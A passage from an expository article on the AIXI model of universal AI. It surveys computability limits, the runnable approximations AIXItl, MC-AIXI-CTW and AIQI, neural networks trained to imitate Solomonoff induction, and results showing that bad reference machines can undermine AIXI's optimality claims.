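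Logicians describe the higher levels of the hierarchy using an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers every question of a certain kind. A halting oracle, for example, can determine whether any given program will stop. Each level covers what a machine could do with an oracle for the level below.

Numbers also differ in how hard they are to compute. A program can calculate π to any precision its user asks for. A lower semicomputable number is harder, because a program can only produce rising estimates that approach it and cannot determine how close they are. A limit-computable number is harder still, because the estimates may go up and down before they settle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes this last level as approximation "to arbitrary but unknown precision". Limit computability is the highest level that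 a computer can approach without an oracle.

Solomonoff's prior is lower semicomputable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes how a computer can run all programs in parallel and add a program's weight to a total whenever it finishes printing the string, so the total can only rise. But prediction requires a conditional probability, which is the prior of the longer string divided by the prior of the string so far. When a new program finishes, it may raise only the denominator or both numbers, so the ratio can rise or fall. In the example above, A's prediction that going left gives a reward of 0.3 starts with a probability of 0.8, falls to 0.57 when C prints, and returns to 0.8 when D does.

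Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, the journal version of their work, brought the results together:

| | What is enough to find it | What is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's prior | approximation from below | computing it |
| Its conditional probabilities | limit computation | computing them, or approximating them only from below or only from above |
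| Exact AIXI | limit computation with a halting oracle | computing it, with any reference machine |
| Epsilon-optimal AIXI | limit computation | computing it, with at least one reference machine |

An epsilon-optimal agent's expected value is always within a chosen small amount, epsilon, of the best possible. The impossibility result in the last row shows that even a fairly rough approximation of AIXI can require solving the halting problem. Leike and Hutter built a reference machine that gives a large weight to one special environment. In this environment, the agent receives a signal that stands for some program and then chooses between two actions. One gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The other gives a reward of 1 forever if the program halts, and otherwise the environment ends. The two actions differ in value by at least 1/8, so any agent within 1/9 of the best possible value has to choose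 the better one, and its choice reveals whether the program halts.

The difficulty comes from learning, not planning. Leike and Hutter show that a program can compute an epsilon-optimal policy if the agent already knows its environment and that environment is computable and never ends. The program only has to look ahead until the remaining rewards are too small to matter. If each cycle's reward is weighted at 99 per cent of the previous one's, rewards more than about 530 cycles ahead make up less than half a per cent of the total weight. The search would eventually finish, though it would take far too long on any real computer.

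Sterkenburg examined whether these grades offer a way around Putnam's argument, by requiring a learning machine to be only lower semicomputable rather than computable. Solomonoff's prior is arguably the best of that class, because on any sequence, a rival that takes 100 bits to describe can gain a total lead of only about 100 bits on the standard logarithmic measure of prediction error. But the conditional probabilities that learning machines need for prediction are only limit computable. If limit-computable predictors count as learning machines, Putnam's recipe still gives, for each one, a limit-computable sequence that it never learns. The same happens at every higher level. So the predictor inside AIXI is not the best predictor of its own degree of computability, and Sterkenburg concludes that Putnam was right.

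### Ties between actions, and worlds that end

Leike and Hutter trace AIXI's worst computability problems to two causes. One is that two actions may have exactly the same value. Either will do, but an exact agent with a fixed rule for ties, such as "go left", must determine whether they are tied. If a program's estimates for left and right are both close to 0.5 and keep getting closer together, the program can never confirm that the two values are equal.

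An epsilon-optimal agent doesn't need to find out which action is exactly best. It could keep its current choice unless the estimate for another action exceeds it by more than a small margin. The estimates eventually settle, so the agent can switch only a finite number of times. With small enough margins, its total loss stays below epsilon. Leike and Hutter add that epsilon can shrink towards zero over the agent's lifetime at any computable rate, so the agent loses very little by giving up exactness.

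The other cause is the way Hutter originally extended AIXI to an infinite horizon. His definition, the iterative value function, adds up the rewards over a history of *m* cycles, weights the total by the probability of that whole history, and then lets *m* grow without limit. Some programs stop printing, which Leike and Hutter interpret as the environment ending. Histories that continue past that end have probability zero, so the rewards before it drop out of the sum, and the agent in effect counts only the rewards in futures that go on forever.

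This can lead to bad choices. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while the other gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no further reward. An agent with the iterative value function chooses the second action. The one-line formula with a fixed lifetime has a milder form of the same feature, because a program that stops printing before cycle *m* contributes nothing.

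Leike and Hutter replaced this with a recursive value function, which counts each reward in the cycle when it arrives, whatever happens later:

$$V_\nu^\pi(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t} \sum_{e_t} \big( \gamma_t r_t + \Gamma_{t+1} V_\nu^\pi(h a_t e_t) \big)\, \nu(e_t \mid h a_t)$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $a_t$ is policy π's next action, $\gamma_t$ is the discount weight of cycle $t$, and $\Gamma_t$ is the sum of the discount weights from cycle $t$ onwards. The value of a history is the next cycle's reward plus the value of the resulting history, averaged over the possible percepts, weighted by their probability.

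The change also makes the value easier to approximate. Rewards are never negative in this setting, so looking further ahead can only add to the expected total. Under the iterative definition, looking further ahead can also reduce the total, because an environment that has lasted a million cycles may still end. To be sure of the value, a program would have to determine that the environment never ends, which is the harder kind of question, like whether a program prints forever. With the recursive value function, the optimal value is limit computable, and so is an epsilon-optimal agent with an infinite horizon.

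*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies conditions under which a program can approximate an agent's value from below, but points out that this does not directly improve on Leike and Hutter's result. Estimates that can only rise don't settle which action is better. If the estimates so far are 0.24 for left and 0.18 for right, right may still overtake left at any time.

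### What "not limit computable" covers

The abstracts of the conference paper and the journal article both state that AIXI is not limit computable. But the theorems prove this only for the iterative value function with an infinite horizon and a specially constructed universal mixture. In that case, even an agent within 1/9 of the best value is not limit computable.

Leike and Hutter prove that no program can compute exact AIXI with the recursive value function, the journal article's standard definition, but that limit computation with a halting oracle can. They do not prove that the oracle is necessary. Their closest result concerns an agent that knows its environment. One action gives a reward of 1 forever. The other does so only if a certain search succeeds, and the environment mixes infinitely many versions, each with a different search. The two actions tie only if every search succeeds,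 so the choice of an agent that breaks ties in favour of the uncertain action would reveal whether they all do. This proves that the exact agent is not limit computable in this environment. The proof does not carry over to AIXI because the environment is not a universal mixture.

How often ties occur may matter a great deal, because if only finitely many histories had a tie, a program could store the right answers for those histories and compare estimates everywhere else. Leike and Hutter leave open whether some universal mixtures give iterative AIXI infinitely many ties, and whether others give it only finitely many. They also do not know whether their hardness result for epsilon-optimal AIXI holds for every reference machine. These open questions do not affect the main positive result, that epsilon-optimal AIXI with the recursive value function is limit computable for every reference machine.

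### Whether an ideal has to be within reach

Leike and Hutter wrote in 2015 that a model which is not limit computable would be "useless to guide practical research". Requiring limit computability has been useful in at least one way, since it led them to replace the iterative value function with one that is also better at maximising expected reward. But the requirement admits some ideals that can't guide research and rules out some that can.

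Limit computability is too weak a standard because even the halting problem is limit computable. An algorithm can output "this program never halts" and change that answer if the program halts. It changes its answer at most once and is eventually right about every program. But people only need help while a program is still running, and during that time the output doesn't tell them whether the program will halt.

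The condition is too strong because a bound doesn't have to be reachable. Exact AIXI may fail the condition merely because of ties, which don't affect the agent's expected reward.

The condition also applies to agents other than AIXI. The journal article ends with a different limit-computable agent, based on Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which explores whenever it expects to learn enough and otherwise acts much like AIXI. Unlike AIXI, this agent is guaranteed that its average shortfall from the best possible value shrinks to zero in every computable environment, as long as its horizon grows slowly enough compared with its age.

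In practice, limit computability gives an engineer an anytime algorithm, a program that can be stopped at any moment and will give a provisional answer. If the program has run long enough, that answer will be close to the correct one. Nothing in the program's output shows when it has run long enough, and no computable formula can give an upper limit on the time needed. If such a formula existed, one could run the program for that long and read off the answer, so the problem would be computable.

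The provisional answers need not improve steadily either. In the example with programs A to D, the agent's first choice was correct, its second was wrong and its third was correct, although the computer had examined more programs each time. The theorems therefore give less support to the hope that Genewein and colleagues express. Limit computability ensures that a program with unlimited time ends up close to AIXI, but doubling the computing power may not bring it any closer. Evidence for steady improvement has to come from particular algorithms, most of which save time by considering a restricted set of environments.

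An agent that stops its calculations after a fixed time is computable, so Putnam's and Legg's results apply to its predictions. It will never learn to predict some computable sequences, however much data it sees. AIXI's guarantees do not automatically apply to it either, so its designers have to show separately that it learns the environments they care about.

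## Programs that approximate AIXI

Every runnable approximation of AIXI leaves something out. Hutter's own version, AIXI*tl*, keeps much of AIXI's generality but would take millions of years to choose one action. A later program, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned to play simple games on a workstation, but it covers only a narrow set of environments. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to imitate universal prediction, and some argue that language models already do so roughly. Researchers disagree about how much of AIXI any of these programs retains.

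### AIXI*tl*: trying every short program

Hutter included a time-bounded agent in his original 2000 paper. Its main limits are that programs may be at most *l* bits long and run for at most *t* steps per cycle.

Hutter found it unhelpful to simply keep AIXI's formula and allow only environments that a program within these limits can simulate, because the agent would still plan by searching every possible future. In chess, it would play at least as well as any brute-force player with time *t* but take 2<sup>*l*</sup> times as long, and brute-force players with a reasonable time limit are very weak.

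AIXI*tl* searches through policies instead. A candidate is any program that reads the history and outputs an action and an estimate of its own future reward. The agent follows the program with the highest estimate, so a program that always output a huge number would always be chosen. To prevent this, Hutter admits only programs for which there is a proof that the estimate never exceeds the true value, which is the program's expected future reward under the universal prior. A computer can approximate this value from below, so there are estimates arbitrarily close to it that provably never exceed it.

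The algorithm works as follows:

1. Before the first cycle, write out every string of a chosen length, *l<sub>P</sub>* bits, and check which ones are valid proofs that some program never overestimates its value. Keep those programs.
2. Discard any program longer than *l* bits.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs on the history. If a program takes more than *t* steps, stop it and set its estimate to 0.
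4. Take the action of the program with the highest estimate, receive the next percept, and return to step 3.

Hutter proved that the winning estimate is at least as high as that of any program that meets the limits on length, time and proof. Roughly speaking, AIXI*tl* solves the problems of AI if any computable solution exists.

This kind of optimality concerns estimates, not rewards. Suppose one program estimates its reward at 5 and would earn 6, while another estimates 3 and would earn 9. AIXI*tl* follows the first because its estimate is higher. Hutter acknowledges that some programs may act well but be unable to justify their actions in time, and that others may have no proof short enough to find. The winning program can also change from one cycle to the next, so a program may have to continue a plan that another one started, which is hard in the same way that taking over someone else's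 chess game halfway through is hard.

Each cycle takes on the order of *t* × 2<sup>*l*</sup> steps. If *l* is 100 bits, about the length of a twelve-letter word in a text file, and *t* is 1,000 steps, there are about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> programs of that length, and one action takes about 10<sup>33</sup> steps. A computer that performed 10<sup>18</sup> steps per second would need about 40 million years, and each extra bit of program length would double the time. The search for proofs takes even longer, because the number of steps grows as *l<sub>P</sub>*² × 2<sup>*l<sub>P</sub>*</sup>, and a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. The theorem therefore doesn't help an engineer find a good program faster than by trying them all.

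Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, gives a program less weight the longer it runs, roughly halving the weight each time the running time doubles. If two programs have the same length, and one prints the data in a thousand steps while the other needs a million, the first gets about a thousand times the weight. A short program that runs for an extremely long time can no longer change the agent's choice, so the predictions become computable. The drawback is that the agent must assume the world is quick to simulate. Genewein and colleagues count agents with such a prior among the more realistic versions of AIXI, but still consider them impractical.

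### MC-AIXI-CTW: a smaller mixture and a sampled future

Before 2009, researchers had run brute-force versions of universal learning only in tiny settings, such as repeated games with two moves per player. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2011) introduced an agent that could handle larger settings. The agent replaced the two parts of AIXI's formula that require the most computation, the sum over all programs and the search through all futures, with approximations.

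The agent uses prediction suffix trees instead of programs. These trees predict the next bit of the history from the most recent bits. A simple tree might make one prediction when the last bit was a 1, and look one bit further back when it was a 0. Each branch ends in a context, and the agent counts the zeros and ones that have followed that context. After *a* zeros and *b* ones, the probability that the next bit is a 1 is (*b* + ½) / (*a* + *b* + 1). For example, after one zero and three ones, the probability is 0.7.

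The agent doesn't know which tree is right, so it mixes the predictions of all trees up to a maximum depth, with more weight on small trees. This mirrors the universal prior's preference for short programs. There are 677 trees with a depth of up to 4 and about 210 billion with a depth of up to 6, and the experiments used depths of 32 to 96. Context-tree weighting, an existing method of data compression, computes the whole mixture exactly without listing the trees. It stores one large tree and gives each node *n* above the maximum depth a blended probability:

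$$P_w^{n} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_{kt}^{n} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_w^{n0}\,P_w^{n1}$$

Here $P_{kt}^{n}$ is the probability of the data if the tree stops at this node and uses its count. The product is the probability if the tree splits into two longer contexts, $n0$ and $n1$. Each new bit changes the values along only one path. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, say the method reduces the computation from about 2<sup>2<sup>*D*</sup></sup> steps to about *D*, where *D* is the maximum depth. To model an environment, they let the trees read the agent's actions but predict only the percepts.

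The agent plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which is also used in programs that play Go. Before each action, it samples many possible futures, from 250 to 25,000 in the results below, and averages their rewards. In each sample, it draws percepts from its mixture and favours actions that have done well so far, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. With enough samples, the averages converge to the values that a full search would find. The agent also updates its mixture within each sampled future, so in principle it can account for the value of gathering information, as AIXI does. In practice, it looked only 2 to 12 cycles ahead, often too few for new information to increase its reward. Veness and colleagues therefore made it take random actions during training, which AIXI never needs to do.

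They tested the agent on eight small tasks. Two were mazes and one was a grid. Every cell looked the same in the grid and in one of the mazes. In Tiger, the agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors before opening one, and in Extended Tiger it must first get up from a chair. The others were tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, rock-paper-scissors against a predictable one, and Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards. The table gives how much experience and search the agent needed to play at or near the best possible level, and its average reward over 5,000 further cycles without random actions. The last column is for a simpler planner that averages the rewards of random futures after each possible next action.

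| Task | Cycles of experience | Sampled futures per action | Average reward | Simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
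| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The agent learned a subtle strategy in rock-paper-scissors. The opponent always repeats rock after winning with it, and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to keep playing scissors until the opponent wins with rock, then answer with paper. This earns an average of 0.25 per round, the same as the agent's score, even though it requires losing a round first. The simpler planner did almost as well on most tasks, though clearly not on Extended Tiger. Veness and colleagues attribute its success to the tasks, which depended more on learning an accurate model than on planning many steps ahead.

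The agent learned slowly by human standards. It needed half a million moves to master noughts and crosses against an opponent who moved at random, and five million cycles to master a three-card game. It still matched or beat two other general-purpose learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every task they could run. It took between 0.1 and 12.6 seconds to choose each action on a workstation of the time.

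The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man with a 17 × 17 maze and about 10<sup>60</sup> possible states. The agent received only 16 bits of observation per cycle, which covered the walls around it, any ghosts or food in direct line of sight, the smell of nearby food, and whether a power pill was active. Its score rose with more experience and more search. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long, empty corridors. With 26 bits per cycle in total and a depth of 96 bits, its trees covered less than four moves of history.

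Veness and colleagues were optimistic that the agent would improve with more computing power, and these results give some support to that view. But more computing power would not remove the limits of its hypothesis class. For example, an environment might give a reward in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. A very short program describes this environment, so AIXI's predictor would learn it quickly. A tree looks back only a fixed distance, so once the gaps between rewards exceed that distance, the same empty stretch precedes every reward and the tree cannot predict when the next one is due. Veness and colleagues also thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. They suggested replacing the most recent bits with answers to yes-or-no questions about the whole history, which would keep the calculation fast but require someone to choose good questions.

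MC-AIXI-CTW shows that one can build a working agent from AIXI's two parts, a mixture that favours simple models and a planner that uses it. But the agent lacks the universality that made AIXI interesting as a bound.

### AIQI: predicting rewards without modelling the world

MC-AIXI-CTW spends much of its running time simulating possible futures. Most practical reinforcement learning agents avoid this by being model-free, which means they learn directly how much reward each action tends to bring, without predicting what they will see. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduced AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), the first model-free agent proven to eventually act almost optimally in very general environments.

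Before each action, AIQI predicts the total discounted reward over the next *H* cycles for every action it could take. It usually chooses the action with the highest predicted reward, and occasionally picks one at random. Like AIXI, it predicts with a mixture of hypotheses, but its hypotheses are about future reward rather than the environment.

The agent finds out the true total only *H* cycles after predicting it, so it cannot immediately learn from its latest predictions. Kim and Lee therefore use *N* separate predictors that take turns, where *N* is at least *H*. By the time a predictor's turn comes again, the agent knows the true total for that predictor's last prediction.

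Kim and Lee proved that for any chosen epsilon, suitable settings make AIQI's expected reward eventually stay within epsilon of the best possible, with probability one, in every environment of the class. AIXI has no such guarantee, because an agent must sometimes act at random to achieve this for small epsilon. The settings are demanding. For an epsilon of 0.1 and a discount of 99 per cent per cycle, the theorem requires a horizon of 917 cycles, 1,307 predictors, reward totals rounded to one of 10,000 levels, and a random action no more than about once in 10,000 cycles. The guarantee compares AIQI only with the best it could still do from its current position, so it can hold even after an early mistake has permanently ruled out high rewards.

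The proof requires the mixture to give some weight to the correct prediction of future reward, a condition called a grain of truth. This is hard to arrange because future reward depends on AIQI's own later actions, which depend on the mixture. Kim and Lee meet the condition with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that can answer questions about programs that consult the device itself. The agent in the theorem is therefore also an ideal that no computer could run. The same method of proof works for Self-AIXI, an earlier agent that predicts its own actions, if it also acts at random occasionally.

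Because AIQI has no model of its environment, it can fail to learn a good policy from another agent's history even where AIXI would succeed. Kim and Lee proved this using an example of the following kind. Suppose the reward for an episode is 1 if every action is "left", 0.2 if the first action is anything else, and 0 if the agent starts with "left" but later deviates. A previous player often started with "left" but completed the sequence only one time in ten, so its reward after starting with "left" averaged 0.1. AIQI therefore learns to start with something else, while AIXI would learn the rule and go left throughout.

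Kim and Lee also built a computable version, AIQI-CTW, which uses context-tree weighting to predict, and compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. Over eight runs per task, AIQI-CTW earned more reward for the same computing time on all three. To keep running times manageable, they gave MC-AIXI-CTW only 10,000 cycles, compared with 100,000 for AIQI-CTW, and on the grid had it sample 40 futures per action instead of the original 500. The experiment supports the claim that AIQI-CTW needs less computation, but does not show that it ends up playing better. Kim and Lee note that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal play with far more computation.

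### Networks trained on random programs

Context-tree weighting is fast because it uses a shortcut that works for one family of models. No one has found a comparable shortcut for a mixture of all programs, but a neural network might learn to imitate the mixture.

Suppose a network is trained on sequences that each come from a randomly chosen source. It learns to predict the next symbol by minimising its log loss, a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the symbol that actually comes next. The best possible network then predicts exactly like a Bayesian mixture of the sources, weighted by how often each one appears in training. If the sources are random programs on a universal machine, that mixture is Solomonoff's. After training, the network adjusts to each new sequence as it reads it, without needing to run the programs.

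Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried this with five types of network in three sizes. They generated random programs in a minimal language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained the networks on outputs of up to 256 symbols. Each network saw about 64 million sequences. Most random programs are dull. They proved that interesting programs can be made more likely without losing universality, as long as every program keeps some chance of appearing. In their language, this made interesting programs 137 times as common.

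Solomonoff's predictions are incomputable, so for random programs there is no exact answer to compare with. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore first trained networks on data from random context trees, for which context-tree weighting gives the best possible predictions. The largest transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, matched its performance, and so did the largest LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. On sequences four times longer than in training, the LSTMs still did well, but the transformers failed.

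Larger networks predicted the output of the random programs better, and every network beat a benchmark calculated from the length of the program that produced the sequence, even though the networks never saw that program. The benchmark is only a loose upper limit on the loss of Solomonoff's method, so beating it doesn't show that a network comes close to the ideal. Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested the networks on 15 tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The transformers trained on random programs did better than chance, though the gain in accuracy was small.

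Their theory assumes unlimited data, a network large enough to represent the mixture, and a training method that finds it. They say plainly that they cannot guarantee their networks are universal. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, asked what happens when training only gets close to the ideal mixture. If a network's average total log loss exceeds the ideal by η bits, and an environment μ has weight $w_\mu$ in the training mixture, the network's total squared prediction error in μ is at most about

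$$1.1 \left( \log_2 \frac{1}{w_\mu} + \frac{\eta}{w_\mu} \right)$$

The first term is what an exact mixture would have, up to a constant factor. The second comes from the approximation, and it can be very large for rare environments. Suppose a certain opening appears in one training sequence in a billion. A network could treat the next million symbols after that opening as coin flips, and its average loss per sequence would rise by no more than about 0.001 bits. This would have little effect on training, but in an environment that always begins with that opening, the network's predictions would be useless for a million symbols.

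Li and Teng proved that for a universal mixture this penalty can grow exponentially with the complexity of the environment, which largely removes the guarantee for every computable environment that makes Solomonoff's method attractive. But the extra error is only on the order of η when averaged over environments in proportion to their weight in training. Badly flawed predictors can therefore have excellent average scores, though the result doesn't show that training usually produces them. It also suggests adding training examples of tasks that matter more in use than their share of the data implies, which lowers the worst-case error.

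### Whether pretraining approximates universal prediction

Language models are trained in a similar way, but on human text instead of the output of random programs. Developers pretrain them to predict the next piece of text by minimising log loss over a very wide range of subjects. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggested that these models' ability to learn a new task from a few examples might be a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff's method.

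Genewein and colleagues argue that current methods might reach superintelligence without meeting a fundamental theoretical barrier. AIQI and Self-AIXI indicate that a good enough predictor could provide most of what an AIXI-like agent needs. The experiments with random programs suggest that training a large network could, in principle, bring its predictions arbitrarily close to the universal ideal. If both points hold, pretraining on internet-scale data is a resource-bounded approximation of the predictor inside AIXI. The remaining step is to add planning, for instance by letting the model search through possible continuations before it acts.

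*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the view that these models approximate Solomonoff induction, and its subtitle adds that self-improvement is not near without "symbolic model synthesis". Finding statistical patterns in data is different from finding the program that produced it. The digits of π look random to a statistical test, but Solomonoff's method learns to predict them because a short program generates them all. A network that only learned how often digits follow one another would never predict them better than chance.

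Even if pretraining produces something like a Bayesian mixture, its weights come from the training data and not from program length. Grau-Moya and colleagues see this as an advantage because people wrote the text and it reflects the tasks people care about, whereas a random program is extremely unlikely to print a chess engine or a play by Shakespeare. But it weakens the link to AIXI. By Li and Teng's analysis, a model could do very well on familiar kinds of text and still fail badly on a simple pattern that was rare in its training data.

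Genewein and colleagues call their arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". They assume that networks can represent the right predictor and that training methods are powerful enough to find it. They list weaknesses in current models that the theory does not explain, including continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning. They also leave open how closely the planning tools developers now build around language models, or the behaviors models learn through reinforcement learning, resemble what AIXI does.

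Genewein and colleagues grant that recent progress has not come mainly from AIXI's theory. They point out that adding computing power to a brute-force search fails on almost every realistic problem, including chess. Progress has come from better starting assumptions, rules of thumb and learned estimates that let a program skip most of the search. AIXI's definition supplies none of these. Genewein and colleagues think engineers may build a superintelligence before anyone unifies the theory with the practice of deep learning.

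## What AIXI assumes before it learns anything

A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to expect one outcome over another when both fit the data. Without one, a learner could never predict anything, since every possible future is consistent with the past. AIXI's bias is to expect the world to have a short program on its reference machine. People often say that AIXI has no bias because its definition contains nothing about objects, space, other people or language, but the preference for short programs is itself a bias.

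Researchers disagree about whether AIXI's prior is enough to start from. For pure prediction, there is a good argument that it is, because data eventually outweigh the choice of the universal machine used to define the prior. The argument fails for an agent that acts, because its beliefs affect its actions, and so determine which data it will ever see.

### How much the machine matters to a predictor

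A preference for short programs doesn't by itself favour the continuation that most people find natural. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) uses the example of a sequence that begins with ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever takes two short lines, while one that prints ten zeros and then ones needs a counter and several more lines, so a predictor that measured length in Python would expect another zero. But someone could design a machine with "ten zeros, then ones" as a basic instruction, and a predictor using that machine would expect a one.

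The usual reply relies on the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs if it first reads an interpreter, a fixed program that translates between them. If an interpreter of *c* bits lets machine B run programs written for machine A, then for every string *x*

$$K_B(x) \le K_A(x) + c$$

The interpreter's length does not depend on *x*, so it matters less and less as the data grow.

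If a sequence has a 1,000-bit program on machine A, and machine B can run A's programs through a 500-bit interpreter, then the sequence has a program of at most 1,500 bits on B. A wrong guess means the predictor gave the correct bit a probability of at most one half, so each wrong guess at least halves the probability it gives the whole sequence. With machine B, that probability can never fall below 2<sup>−1,500</sup>, because the program alone contributes at least that much. The predictor can therefore make at most 1,500 wrong guesses, compared with 1,000 for machine A, a difference that would barely affect its error rate over a billion bits.

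Other ways of counting errors give smaller numbers. One is to add up, over the whole sequence, the probability that the predictor did not assign to the correct bit. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* bounds this total by the program's length times the natural logarithm of 2, so the interpreter adds at most about 347. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives Solomonoff's own bound, on the expected squared error, which is half as large, so the interpreter adds about 173 to it.

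The same reasoning limits how many extra mistakes a predictor can make because it lacks some piece of knowledge. If a description of everyday physics takes a million bits, a predictor that starts without it makes at most a million more mistakes. At 65,000 bits per cycle, the agent Hutter had in mind would handle a million bits in about 15 cycles. This is a strong reason to think an ideal predictor needs no built-in knowledge of the world. However, the theorem doesn't limit when the mistakes happen, and some may come late or concern the questions that matter most.

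### One wrong action can cost everything

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors and can't go back. The left door gives a reward of 1 in every cycle forever, and the right door gives 0 forever. A 500-bit interpreter again separates the two machines.

| Possible world | Length on machine A | Length on machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Left is good, right is fatal | 100 bits | 600 bits |
| Right is good, left is fatal | 600 bits | 100 bits |

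AIXI with machine A goes left and receives the highest possible reward. With machine B, it considers the right door the better bet by odds of 2<sup>500</sup> to 1, so it goes right. Its first percept shows that it was wrong, and it predicts perfectly from then on, but that one mistake means it never receives any reward.

The length of the interpreter hardly matters. Even if the two programs differed by a single bit, AIXI would favor the shorter one by odds of 2 to 1 and walk through the wrong door. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), uses a similar pair of worlds to show that any agent without prior knowledge must do badly in at least one of them. For AIXI, which one depends on the reference machine, which its definition leaves open.

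### Priors that make AIXI obey any policy

AIXI may not do well even in worlds where mistakes can be undone. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any computable policy π, however foolish, there is a reference machine that makes AIXI follow π for as long as π brings in more than a small amount of reward.

They start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and define a punishing environment, ν. It behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, the reward is 0 forever. They then combine the two:

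$$\xi' := \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

The new mixture still gives some weight to every environment in AIXI's hypothesis class, so it is a universal mixture. Leike and Hutter call it a dogmatic prior because the agent sticks to an arbitrary doctrine, expecting to be punished if it deviates.

Suppose π is "do nothing", and doing nothing is worth 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Let ε be 0.05. As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no percept can change their relative weights, which stay at 1 to 0.05. If the agent deviates, its expected value is 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so the weighted average is at most 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048. Doing nothing is worth about four times as much, so AIXI does nothing and never finds out that deviating would not have been punished.

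A dogmatic prior can also make AIXI do badly at easy tasks. Leike and Hutter consider a task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior would score 1/3, worse than flipping a coin. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem because it ignores threats about the distant future.

The dogmatic machine barely differs from an ordinary one by the standards of the invariance theorem. With an ε of 0.05, it needs an interpreter of only about five bits to run ordinary programs, and a predictor that used it would make at most about five more mistakes. But AIXI with this machine could follow the wrong policy forever, so there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

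Leike and Hutter also describe an indifference prior for an agent with a fixed lifetime of *m* cycles. Their machine treats the first *m* bits of each program as a mask that determines when the environment swaps the agent's two actions. All masks are equally likely, so the agent expects the same percepts whatever it does. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter admit that this machine is unnatural, since it has no programs of *m* bits or fewer and the construction fails if the agent's lifetime increases.

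Leike's thesis also gives a prior that disables AIXI*tl*, the time-bounded version that runs only programs proven never to overestimate their own reward. The reference machine searches for a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic while it runs each program, and would output an impossible value if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the machine never finds one and behaves exactly like a normal machine. But by Gödel's theorem, arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXI*tl* can't prove that any program avoids overestimating its reward, and it has no programs to run.

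All three results show that some universal machines are bad reference machines for AIXI, so "choose any universal machine" is not an adequate instruction for building an ideal agent. The results don't show that AIXI would misbehave with a reference machine based on Python or any other language that people use.

### What happened to the optimality claims

Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had cited this property in 2003 as part of the evidence for his claim that AIXI was universally optimal.

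To prove this, suppose another policy seems to beat policy π. The two must choose different actions after some shared history. There is an environment that reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever otherwise. The other policy does worse than π in this environment, so it doesn't beat π everywhere. The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only needs to store one finite history and one action. In the earlier example with two environments, a generalist policy beat another policy only because the example left out all the environments where the losing policy does better.

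AIXI is still Bayes-optimal, but only relative to its prior, and the same is true of its top score on the Legg–Hutter measure. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI defined with one universal Turing machine can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score when the measure uses another. Suppose AIXI's first action is to go left. A legitimate version of the measure could give 99 per cent of the weight to a world where going left first leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI would score at most 0.01, while an agent that went right would score at least 0.99. Another version gives almost the highest score to an agent that always does nothing.

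Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence", though they allowed that it may still serve as a gold standard. This conclusion is harder to dismiss because Hutter, who proposed AIXI, co-wrote the paper. It also weakens AIXI as an upper bound on intelligence, because the definition of intelligence gives no reason to prefer the scale that uses AIXI's own universal Turing machine.

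### AIXI stops exploring, whatever its prior

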